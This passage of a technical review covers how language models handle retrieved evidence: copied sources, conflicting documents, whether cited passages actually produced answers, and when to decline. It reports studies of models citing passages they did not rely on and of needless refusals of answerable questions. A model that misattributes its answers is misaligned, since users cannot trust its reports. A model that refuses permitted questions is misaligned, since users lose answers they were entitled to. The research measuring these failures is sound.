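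Partly dependent sources provide more information than copies of a single source, but less than the same number of independent sources. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for numerical estimates whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ: k sources provide as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2.

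Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the collection and missed many matching articles.

They also showed four models false claims about invented people, reported by invented outlets, and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims. For the last column, they added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

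| Model | One report | Three copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three copies of one story provide as much evidence as a single report, and the model had accepted single reports 64% of the time, but with the note it never accepted the copied stories. When it could also answer "Unsure", it did so every time.

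Paraphrases of one document can also change a model's answer more often than distinct documents do. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes/no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. When an answer did change, however, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases, about 1.4 on average compared with 2.0.

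A system can remove copies before the model reads them, but rewording makes them hard to detect. The text-matching method that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checked whether a report added new names, separated these rewrites well from independent reports, but it recognised only 17% of the real articles that drew on the same source.

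Documents can share a source without being copies of each other. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts sources as independent only if they rest on separately gathered evidence, such as different interviews, experiments or datasets. By this standard, two papers about one clinical trial count as a single source.

A model may identify two papers as reports of the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report of a migraine drug trial and asked which of two further papers came from a different trial. It chose correctly in all ten runs. In five separate runs, they asked it to weigh the evidence for the drug, and each time it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent support. They found the same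 pattern for two other treatments. In two later cases, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four of five runs to none.

Counting each source once can discard real evidence, though. Suppose a source sends three agreeing reports, each right 65% of the time, about a question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Their answer is 65% likely to be right if the reports are copies, but 86% likely if their errors are independent. Shao and colleagues told models how strongly the reports depended on one another. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once, which made their probability estimates less accurate. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates less accurate when errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies.

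### When sources disagree

Voting also fails when sources disagree for reasons other than error. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify the search results for 458 questions, about nine results per question.

| Relation between sources | Questions | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | One source dates the *Titanic*'s departure to 10 April 1912, another to April 1912 | Answers directly |
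| Complementary information | 115 | Public transport is faster than driving in some cities but not others | Combines the partial answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Sources disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describes the main views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Sources count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Gives the latest figure |
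| Misinformation | 5 | One source gives a season's final date as its release date | Ignores the false source |

A majority vote among passages could select an outdated figure because more pages repeat it, or hide a real scientific dispute. Voting works best for filtering out misinformation, and even then only if the sources are independent.

Cattan and colleagues tested whether models responded appropriately to each type. The next table shows the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning when it received an ordinary prompt, when it first predicted the type, and when the researchers told it the type.

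| Type | Ordinary prompt | Predicts the type first | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model often presented only one side of a dispute or strongly favoured one side. Telling the model the type of conflict helped least with outdated or false information, perhaps because it still had to work out which source was right.

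Across six model configurations, success rose from 59–68% with an ordinary prompt to 88–91% when the models were told the type of disagreement. For questions with a single right answer, the share of responses that included it hardly changed, so the improvement was mostly in how the models handled the disagreement. This improvement may overstate the practical benefit, because the grading criteria depended on the type, so telling the models the type gave them a strong hint about the criteria. A working system would also have to identify the type itself, which the tested models did correctly only 53–65% of the time.

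Some newer systems deal with disagreement between pieces of evidence before writing the answer. *ArbGraph* (2026) tries to resolve the contradictions. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) instead converts unresolved disagreement into a measure of uncertainty, so that averaging doesn't hide it.

Documents returned by a single search can also conflict in several ways at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about Michael Jordan's birth year. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, and a false document gives 1998. A good answer gives both men's birth years and leaves out the false date.

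MADAM-RAG runs a separate copy of the model on each document. Another model call summarises the answers, and each copy can then revise its answer using the summary. This prevents a document from being lost in a long prompt, and lets information from one document influence how another is interpreted in later rounds. Each round requires one model call per document, plus the call for the summary.

With Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG improved on other methods by up to 11.4 points on questions with ambiguous names and 15.8 points on questions with false documents. The researchers also built a harder set of questions that mixes ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones. On this set, the best existing method with the same model got 32.6% of answers exactly right. Existing methods did worse as the number of documents supporting each answer became more uneven. MADAM-RAG reduced this problem but didn't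 eliminate it. Several copies of a false document would still cause several of its model runs to start from the same wrong answer.

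## Whether the cited source produced the answer

Readers can check whether a cited source supports a claim by opening it. They would find, for example, the contradictions that Walters and colleagues found between outdated answers and their sources. But they can't tell from the source whether the model relied on it.

A model asked for Germany's capital may answer Berlin from memory and then cite a source that fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Checking whether the source supports the answer would rule out a document that mentions only Berlin's nightlife but not one that names Berlin as the capital, even though both citations would mislead readers about where the answer came from.

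### Planting words from the answer in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a document just because it contained words from the answer. They used Command R+, an open-weight model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers, on Natural Questions:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document.
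3. The model answers again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites that document for the phrase.

The model cited 12% of the altered documents that came from a random source. It cited 57% of those it had earlier judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

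In a test designed to provoke unfaithful citations, the model cited 57% of the altered documents, which Wallat and colleagues describe as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations. The test does not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also does not show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the original document and then cited the wrong one. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

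Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5 7B. They took four consecutive words from a cited sentence and added them to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

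The model switched to the altered passage for 14.0% of cited sentences on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set that uses web pages. These rates include cases in which the planted words didn't reappear in the answer. Excluding those cases would raise the highest rate to only about 25%, so including them doesn't explain most of the difference from 57%. Some of the difference may arise because Command R+ wrote an answer without citations before writing one with them.

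Khan and Bhuyan also added a control without the planted words. This mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited 79% to 90% of these passages somewhere in its answer, which looks like widespread post-rationalisation. Without them it cited 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure is for documents of this kind, but they had no such control.

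Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Given the same passages, the agents followed planted words about as often as the original model, and one did slightly worse. The test could have missed a change of less than about 7 points.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B suggests why planted words work. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a document that answered them or an unrelated one. They then copied some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other to see which ones controlled the citation. Copying the numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in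 both runs. Copying the numbers at the answer had less effect.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model's citations depend largely on matching names between the question and the document, a process that can run alongside answering. But the unrelated documents were about other subjects, so matching names was a reliable shortcut in this test. A document about Uganda that didn't name its capital would be a harder test.

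### Changing the evidence and asking again

Planting words in a passage tests what makes a model cite it. To test whether the answer depends on the passage, an experimenter has to change what the passage says and ask the question again.

| Change | Sign of reliance | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited passage | The answer changes, or the model declines to answer | Another passage may state the same fact, or the model may turn to memory only once the passage is gone |
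| Change the value it states | The answer takes the new value | The old value may remain elsewhere in the context, or the new one may be implausible |
| Replace it with an irrelevant passage | The answer changes, or the model declines to answer | Other passages or memory may supply the same answer, as with removal |

Unlike removing a passage, replacing it keeps the number of passages constant. If the model repeats its answer and cites the irrelevant replacement, the citation is clearly wrong. Changing a value gives the clearest result because the passages and the model's memory then lead to different answers. For example, an experimenter could change Bong Joon-ho's birth year from 1969 to 1966 in every passage. An answer of 1966 must have come from the passages, and an answer of 1969 probably came from memory.

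Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused* with six open-weight models on ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers. They picked a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They excluded cases where the question also contained the value, or where the new answer gave neither the original value nor the replacement. The table shows how many of the remaining answers repeated the original value, and how often the models cited a source when they repeated it and when they gave the replacement.

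| Model | Repeated the original value | Cited, original value | Cited, new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

All but the two smallest models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they answered from the passages. For instance, when the altered passages gave a false date for the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5 7B still answered that it began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

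These rates depend heavily on how the experimenter edits the text. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles unchanged, so a passage could state 2029 in its text under the title "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that answered 2016 might have taken it from the title. When they also changed the titles and excluded values that appeared in the question, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

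Models also repeat the original value more often when the new one is implausible. Qwen2.5 7B did so 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% for the usual change of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage carefully. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5 14B's output included an open objection to the source, such as a note after one answer that the date seemed too late. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages because they give the new value.

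Even a plausible edit creates a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training. A model might have taken 1969 from the original passage and still not switch to 1966, because it had also learned the right year in training. The test therefore measures whether the answer changes when the evidence does, which is how Wallat and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness, but it can't establish where the original answer came from.

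Asking again after an edit is also too slow to do for every answer, so Abbas and colleagues looked for quicker ways to detect remembered answers. They measured how often each method rated a remembered answer as more suspicious than one taken from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. The usual support check, which uses an entailment model to judge whether one text follows from another, scored 51% on average.

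The entailment models must have missed the changed numbers, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from every passage, leaving no source that supported a remembered answer. A better checker might have caught the changes. The researchers' explanation, that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with it, can't account for this result, but it holds for unaltered passages. If memory and the passage agree, no check of support can show which one the model used.

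One method removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It scored between 54% and 67%, depending on the model. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and they averaged 79%. But these methods mostly detect what the model knows rather than what it used to answer. Qwen2.5 7B could give 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. At most 45% of the answers that the researchers' own detector flagged had come from memory, so most of its warnings would have been false.

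### Scoring the answer and its citations together

Banerjee and colleagues have models cite line numbers, so they can also compute a joint score, which counts a response only if the answer is right and the citations include every needed line. In their news test with all the gold articles, GPT-5's joint score was 28%, compared with 86% for its answers alone. Sonnet 4.5's was 8%, compared with 82%.

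In the news test, this measure did not penalize citing extra lines. If the search missed a fact, that fact was also removed from the list of lines to cite, so missing evidence could make the task easier. With four retrieved passages, GPT-5's joint score was 34%, although the passages contained all the needed facts for only 14% of the questions.

A more controlled test hid two facts in 10,000 to 1,000,000 characters of text from books. The primary fact was about a person, such as that Stuart had been vegan for years, and the secondary fact was about food, such as that brandade is made with salted cod. In this example, the model had to name the character who couldn't eat brandade. The table shows how often seven of the models cited each fact.

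| Model | Primary fact (the person) | Secondary fact (the food) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

Sonnet 4.5 often left out the food, which looks like incomplete citing. But many models know from training that brandade contains fish. If Sonnet relied on that knowledge, leaving out the line was an accurate account of what it used, and the joint score penalised it anyway. GPT-5 may have known the same fact and cited the line without needing it. The score measures whether a model cites the right lines, not whether it relied on them. (Memory can't explain o3-mini's results, since it left out the invented fact about the person more often.)

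Banerjee and colleagues also replaced the food fact with a false one, such as the claim that falafel contains minced lamb. This comes closer to testing reliance, because a model that answers from memory has no basis for concluding that a vegan can't eat falafel. It could still guess the name because the question implies that someone can't eat it.

On average, the false facts lowered answer accuracy from 76.2% to 69.2% and the joint score from 49.9% to 44.0%. The gap between these averages narrowed slightly, from 26.3 to 25.2 percentage points, although Banerjee and colleagues describe a widening gap between the two measures. The joint score fell more in proportion, by 12% compared with 9% for answer accuracy.

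Asking for citations can also change the answers. On book texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, it raised accuracy by 9 to 19 points for Claude Sonnet and Gemini models, but gpt-oss-120b didn't benefit. Each combination of length and question type had only 16 cases per model. Besides requesting citations, the prompt differed from the other one by telling the model to answer only from the text and allowing it to reply that the question was unanswerable.

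The news test is a cleaner comparison because its prompts differed only in the request for citations. When asked for citations, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 68% to 82% and GPT-5's from 82% to 86%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 80% to 78%. With 50 questions, only Sonnet's change is large enough to suggest a real effect. On 200 questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 75% to 54%, and Nemotron's fell by even more. Weaker models may struggle to answer while keeping track of line numbers.

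Any benefit may come more from reasoning through the evidence than from citing it. On two-step book questions, asking for up to three sentences of reasoning and no citations scored an average of 27 points higher than the citation prompt.

### Checking each part of an answer

An answer can be well supported in one part and unsupported in another. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, check the parts separately. They split a question into smaller ones, called facets, and retrieve five passages for each. An entailment model then compares the answer to each facet with each passage:

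support = probability that the passage implies the answer − probability that it contradicts the answer

The question of when *Parasite*'s director was born has two parts, who directed the film and when that person was born. If a passage supports "Bong Joon-ho" but none supports "1969", the system can search again for the birth year or warn the user that the year is unsupported. A single score for the whole answer could hide the missing support.

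To find out why a facet fails, Elchafei and colleagues have the model answer it three ways: from the passages alone, from the passages and its own knowledge, and without passages. If the model fails without passages but succeeds when restricted to them, the evidence helped. If it fails when restricted to relevant passages but succeeds when it can also use its own knowledge, they conclude that memory overrode the evidence.

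Researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 11,007 facets of medical questions. Evidence helped with 38.1% of them, and memory overrode evidence in 28.4%. The researchers attributed only 7.0% to failed retrieval and concluded that the main problem is how models use evidence.

The categories don't separate the causes well enough to show this. A passage can be on topic but lack the answer. A model restricted to the passages should then decline, and one that answers correctly from memory hasn't overridden the passage. All three models used the same retriever, but the label for failed retrieval applied to 20.6% of the facets for Gemini and at most 0.2% for the other two, so the difference must come from how the models responded.

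The checks are also easier to set up in an experiment than in a working system. For HotpotQA, Elchafei and colleagues made the facets from the gold sentences, which a working system doesn't have. They produced about eight facets per question, so with five passages, each answer needs about 40 checks.

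## Recognising insufficient evidence and declining to answer

Suppose a search for "Where was *Parasite*'s director born?" returns two passages. One names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director, and the other gives his year of birth, 1969. Both are relevant, but neither gives his birthplace, so a model that relies only on these passages should decline to answer.

### What makes a context sufficient

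*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it gives a plausible answer to the question without outside knowledge. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace, so a context that gives the wrong city is still sufficient. This lets a system judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, but the judgment doesn't protect against false documents.

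The context must also settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It would be enough if the context also said that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. *SURE-RAG* (2026) also counts evidence as insufficient when passages conflict and nothing resolves the conflict.

### How often models decline

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels for 93% of 115 question-context pairs, compared with 81% for checking whether the context contained the reference answer. The table shows how four models responded to the same pairs, with sufficiency determined by the human labels.

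| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

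On three larger question sets, the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose context a model had labelled insufficient. Some were yes/no questions, which the models could have answered by guessing. In other cases, the context and the model's memory each supplied part of the answer. For example, one question was about the role that the star of the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The context listed the film's actresses, but the role had to come from the model's memory. Some of the labels were also wrong. Joren and colleagues think most of the correct answers were already in the models' memory.

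A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these right answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. A simple statistical model used both to predict the risk of error, and the system declined when the risk was too high. Among the answers the system gave, the share that were right was 2–10% higher than with the model's confidence alone, though adding the label did not improve results for Gemma on MuSiQue. The labels came from a smaller model that split long contexts into pieces and checked whether any single piece was sufficient. It could therefore miss evidence spread across two pieces.

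Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B after replacing a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer only 1% to 2% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 12% before.

Newer models have superseded all of these, so the rates are out of date. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, most of them newer, on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The game's wiki, as of March 2025, contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 were about features added to the wiki only later, so the retrieved passages didn't contain the answers and, as far as the researchers could tell, neither did the models' memories. The next table shows some of the results with five retrieved passages.

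| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions | Admitted not knowing on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.6% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0% | 77.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.6% | 72.9% | 33.0% |

Larger models answered more accurately but were no better at declining to answer when the evidence was insufficient. Gemma's high score warrants some caution because the researchers used the same model to check which questions the older wiki could answer, and kept only those that passed.

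Some responses that looked like refusals were actually wrong answers. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed, so it would give 0 points. The item had been added to the game, and the correct answer was 4. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because an item's absence from old documents doesn't show that it doesn't exist. Qwen3.5 models made this mistake especially often.

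Retrieval raised the average rate of admitting ignorance from 17.1% to 56.4%. Joren and colleagues had found that retrieval made models decline less often, but they counted all questions, including those the retrieved text had made answerable, for which fewer refusals are an improvement.

### Judging sufficiency before the model answers

Chen and colleagues told 12 open-weight reader models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of 300 questions whose documents had insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions whose documents had sufficient evidence. Phi-4, which gave the fewest unsupported answers, refused 18.3% of the answerable questions.

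The researchers therefore developed RINSE, which scores how sufficient the evidence is before the reader model receives it. To test such a method, they give it a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case and count how often it scores the sufficient one higher. Ties count as half, so random guessing averages 0.5.

Careless test construction can make this easy without any judgment of sufficiency:

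- Deleting a needed passage makes the insufficient set smaller. On one existing dataset whose evidence sets differed in size, simply counting the passages scored 0.891.
- Pairing a passage with an unrelated question leaves few words in common. Counting shared words scored 0.993 on such pairs, but only 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the passage.
- Replacing a needed passage with a distractor keeps the number of passages the same, but the distractor usually shares fewer important words with the question. On HotpotQA, a score based on the passage with the lowest overlap reached 0.941.

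Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of test but couldn't remove all the clues, and they measured those that remained. On HotpotQA, a classifier that saw only the passages, without the question, still scored 0.763, so part of any method's score there may come from such clues.

RINSE combines three signals:

1. It splits the question into short overlapping pieces and checks how well the passages cover each one. This can reveal that the passages never mention a birthplace.
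2. A small question-answering model looks for a stretch of text that it prefers to the option "no answer". This helps with passages that are on topic but contain no answer.
3. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model reads the question with the five most relevant passages. RINSE compares the model's internal numbers with the typical difference between sufficient and insufficient sets in its training data. This can detect evidence spread across passages.

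Larger sets tend to get higher scores, so RINSE subtracts the value expected for a set of that size. It then puts the signals on a common scale and adds them with equal weight.

Across six datasets, RINSE scored 0.837 on average. The best earlier method, Self-RAG's relevance model, scored 0.746, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784 when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. On HotpotQA pairs tied on the word-overlap clue, RINSE's score fell from 0.853 to 0.776 but was still the highest.

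The comparison with Luna is less favourable to RINSE than it looks. Luna answered only yes or no, so it gave both versions in a pair the same label 26% to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset, and each tie scored half a point. To average 0.784 with that many ties, it must have been right in at least 88% of the pairs where its labels differed. RINSE is better at ranking evidence, but this test doesn't show that it makes better yes-or-no decisions. RINSE's main advantage may be that it takes only about 37 milliseconds on one GPU.

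A working system has to use the score to decide whether to answer. When RINSE was used to decide whether to call each of the 12 readers, the share of cases with insufficient evidence that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of cases with sufficient evidence that got one also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. The check prevented some unsupported answers but also caused a substantial number of needless refusals.

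### Wrong answers and needless refusals

Coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right) describe this trade-off. Selective accuracy alone can make an overcautious system look good, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at equal coverage.

Which balance is best depends on the cost of a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this measure:

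value per question = [(1 − t) × right answers − t × wrong answers] / all questions

A refusal scores 0 and an answer with probability p of being right scores p − t on average, so the system should answer only when p is above t. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains when t = 0.5, and four times as much when t = 0.8. The next table applies the measure to invented results for 100 questions.

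| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Value, t = 0.2 | Value, t = 0.5 | Value, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Decline the 20 least certain | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Decline the 50 least certain | 45 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Each policy is best under one of the three penalties for a wrong answer. The first 20 refusals prevent 14 wrong answers and lose 6 right ones. The next 30 prevent only 11 wrong answers and lose 19 right ones, which is worthwhile only if giving a wrong answer is substantially worse than withholding a right one.

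*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports that, with Llama 3.1 8B, raising the threshold for answering from 0.05 to 0.30 lowered coverage from 84.0% to 74.3% and the error rate among answers from 27.1% to 21.0%. Per 100 questions, that prevents about 7 wrong answers and loses between 2 and 3 right ones.

A model that judged uncertainty better would give fewer unsupported answers and refuse fewer answerable questions, but training a model to decline may just make it more cautious. Thakur and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5 3B that other researchers had trained this way. It declined to answer 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that poor passages made models overconfident, yet could also lead the same models to refuse questions they could otherwise answer.

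### Prompts and the amount of text

An instruction to stay within the documents can work very well when the gap is obvious. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models short reference texts that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Mohammadi then tested the effect of adding one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the text and to say which parts it didn't cover. Unsupported claims about the missing parts fell from 71% to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person.

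Models have more difficulty detecting that an answer is missing when they are given many pages on related subjects. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 200 Wikipedia pages, either all at once or in smaller groups. When using groups, they instructed the model to report that the answer was not found if a group didn't contain it, and then gave it the next group. When a group had no relevant page, the model still gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing a refusal, made no significant difference. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because pages not marked as relevant could still contain the answer.

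Small groups contain fewer distractors, but the model has to reject more groups before it reaches the evidence. Groups of 60 pages worked best. When the model started with the highest-ranked pages, it processed fewer than 0.5 irrelevant groups per question before a relevant one. In reverse order it processed 3.8, and accuracy was considerably lower. In the normal order, the method did about as well on Natural Questions as reading 100 pages at once (57.8% against 57.2%), but read only 77 pages on average.

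Thakur and colleagues found a similar drawback with much shorter contexts. When Llama 3.3 70B received five passages instead of one, its accuracy rose from 50.2% to 67.9%, but the rate at which it declined to answer fell from 81.7% to 75.3%. With ten passages, accuracy was almost unchanged at 68.0%, and the rate of declining fell further, to 69.0%.

Even very strong models seldom decline to answer unless told to. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions, deleted the passages that answered them from a search index, and let models search it. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer at most 2% of the questions. The next table shows the results when the researchers told it to reply "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence.

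| Opus 5.5, answer deleted | Declined | Right from memory | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no instruction | 0.4% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Natural Questions, instruction | 21.4% | 22.2% | 50.6% |
| HotpotQA, no instruction | 2.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA, instruction | 20.0% | 29.0% | 44.0% |

On Natural Questions, nearly all the added refusals replaced right answers, and the model kept giving wrong ones. These refusals followed the instruction, since the documents didn't support the answers they replaced. Strict matching may have counted some right answers as wrong. The instruction did not reduce accuracy when the evidence was in the index.

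### Responding to a gap

A system that detects missing evidence doesn't have to refuse at once.

| Response | Reasonable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search again | The missing fact is clear and probably available | The model mistakes another near-miss for the answer |
| Answer in part | Some parts of the question are useful separately | The model overstates what the evidence shows |
| Answer from memory, with a label | The fact is stable and well known, and a mistake costs little | The answer is wrong or outdated |
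| Abstain | A mistake is costly, or the fact is recent or private and searches have failed | The user gets no answer although the collection may contain it |

When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more searches, accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, while the rate at which models admitted they didn't know the answer to unanswerable questions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first declined a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. More searching could add little on the answerable questions because the first search had already found the needed passage for 91% of them. It should help more on multi-hop questions, where a first search often misses something. But in *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), giving ten models a search tool overturned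 20% to 67% of their correct refusals.

A partial answer suits an applicant who asks a university whether their degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether their grades are high enough. If the documents cover only the first two questions, the system can answer those and leave the third unanswered. Most of the mistakes that remained in Mohammadi's test were overstatements, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a required score of 6.5. Such changes are easy to miss. When a stronger model judged the same answers, the measured share of covered parts with an added or strengthened claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama.

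Opus 5.5 was wrong more often than right when the evidence was missing, so an answer from memory needs a label that users will take seriously.

If a refusal is important, the builder can enforce it outside the model. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the search results with a message that the search had found nothing reliable. Three models, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, then declined 84% of unanswerable questions on average, up from 24%, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered despite the message. For such models, the system would have to withhold the answer. It would also need a good way to detect unanswerable questions, because the experiment relied on perfect knowledge of which ones they were. With Qwen3 8B, a language model that checked the passages instead caught 61% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 71% of those from HotpotQA, but also blocked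 28% and 36% of the answerable ones.

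## Search agents that find evidence but do not open or use it

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, what to read and when to answer. It writes a query, a retriever returns a ranked list of documents, and the agent sees short previews of the top few. It can then open a document, search again or answer. The text it receives usually stays in its context, so previews from the first search are still there at the thirtieth.

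This loop adds places where evidence can get lost. The retriever may return the right document too far down the list for the agent to see it, the preview may omit the important lines, or the agent may never open the document. The agent may also run out of time or space before it answers.

### A collection with the evidence marked

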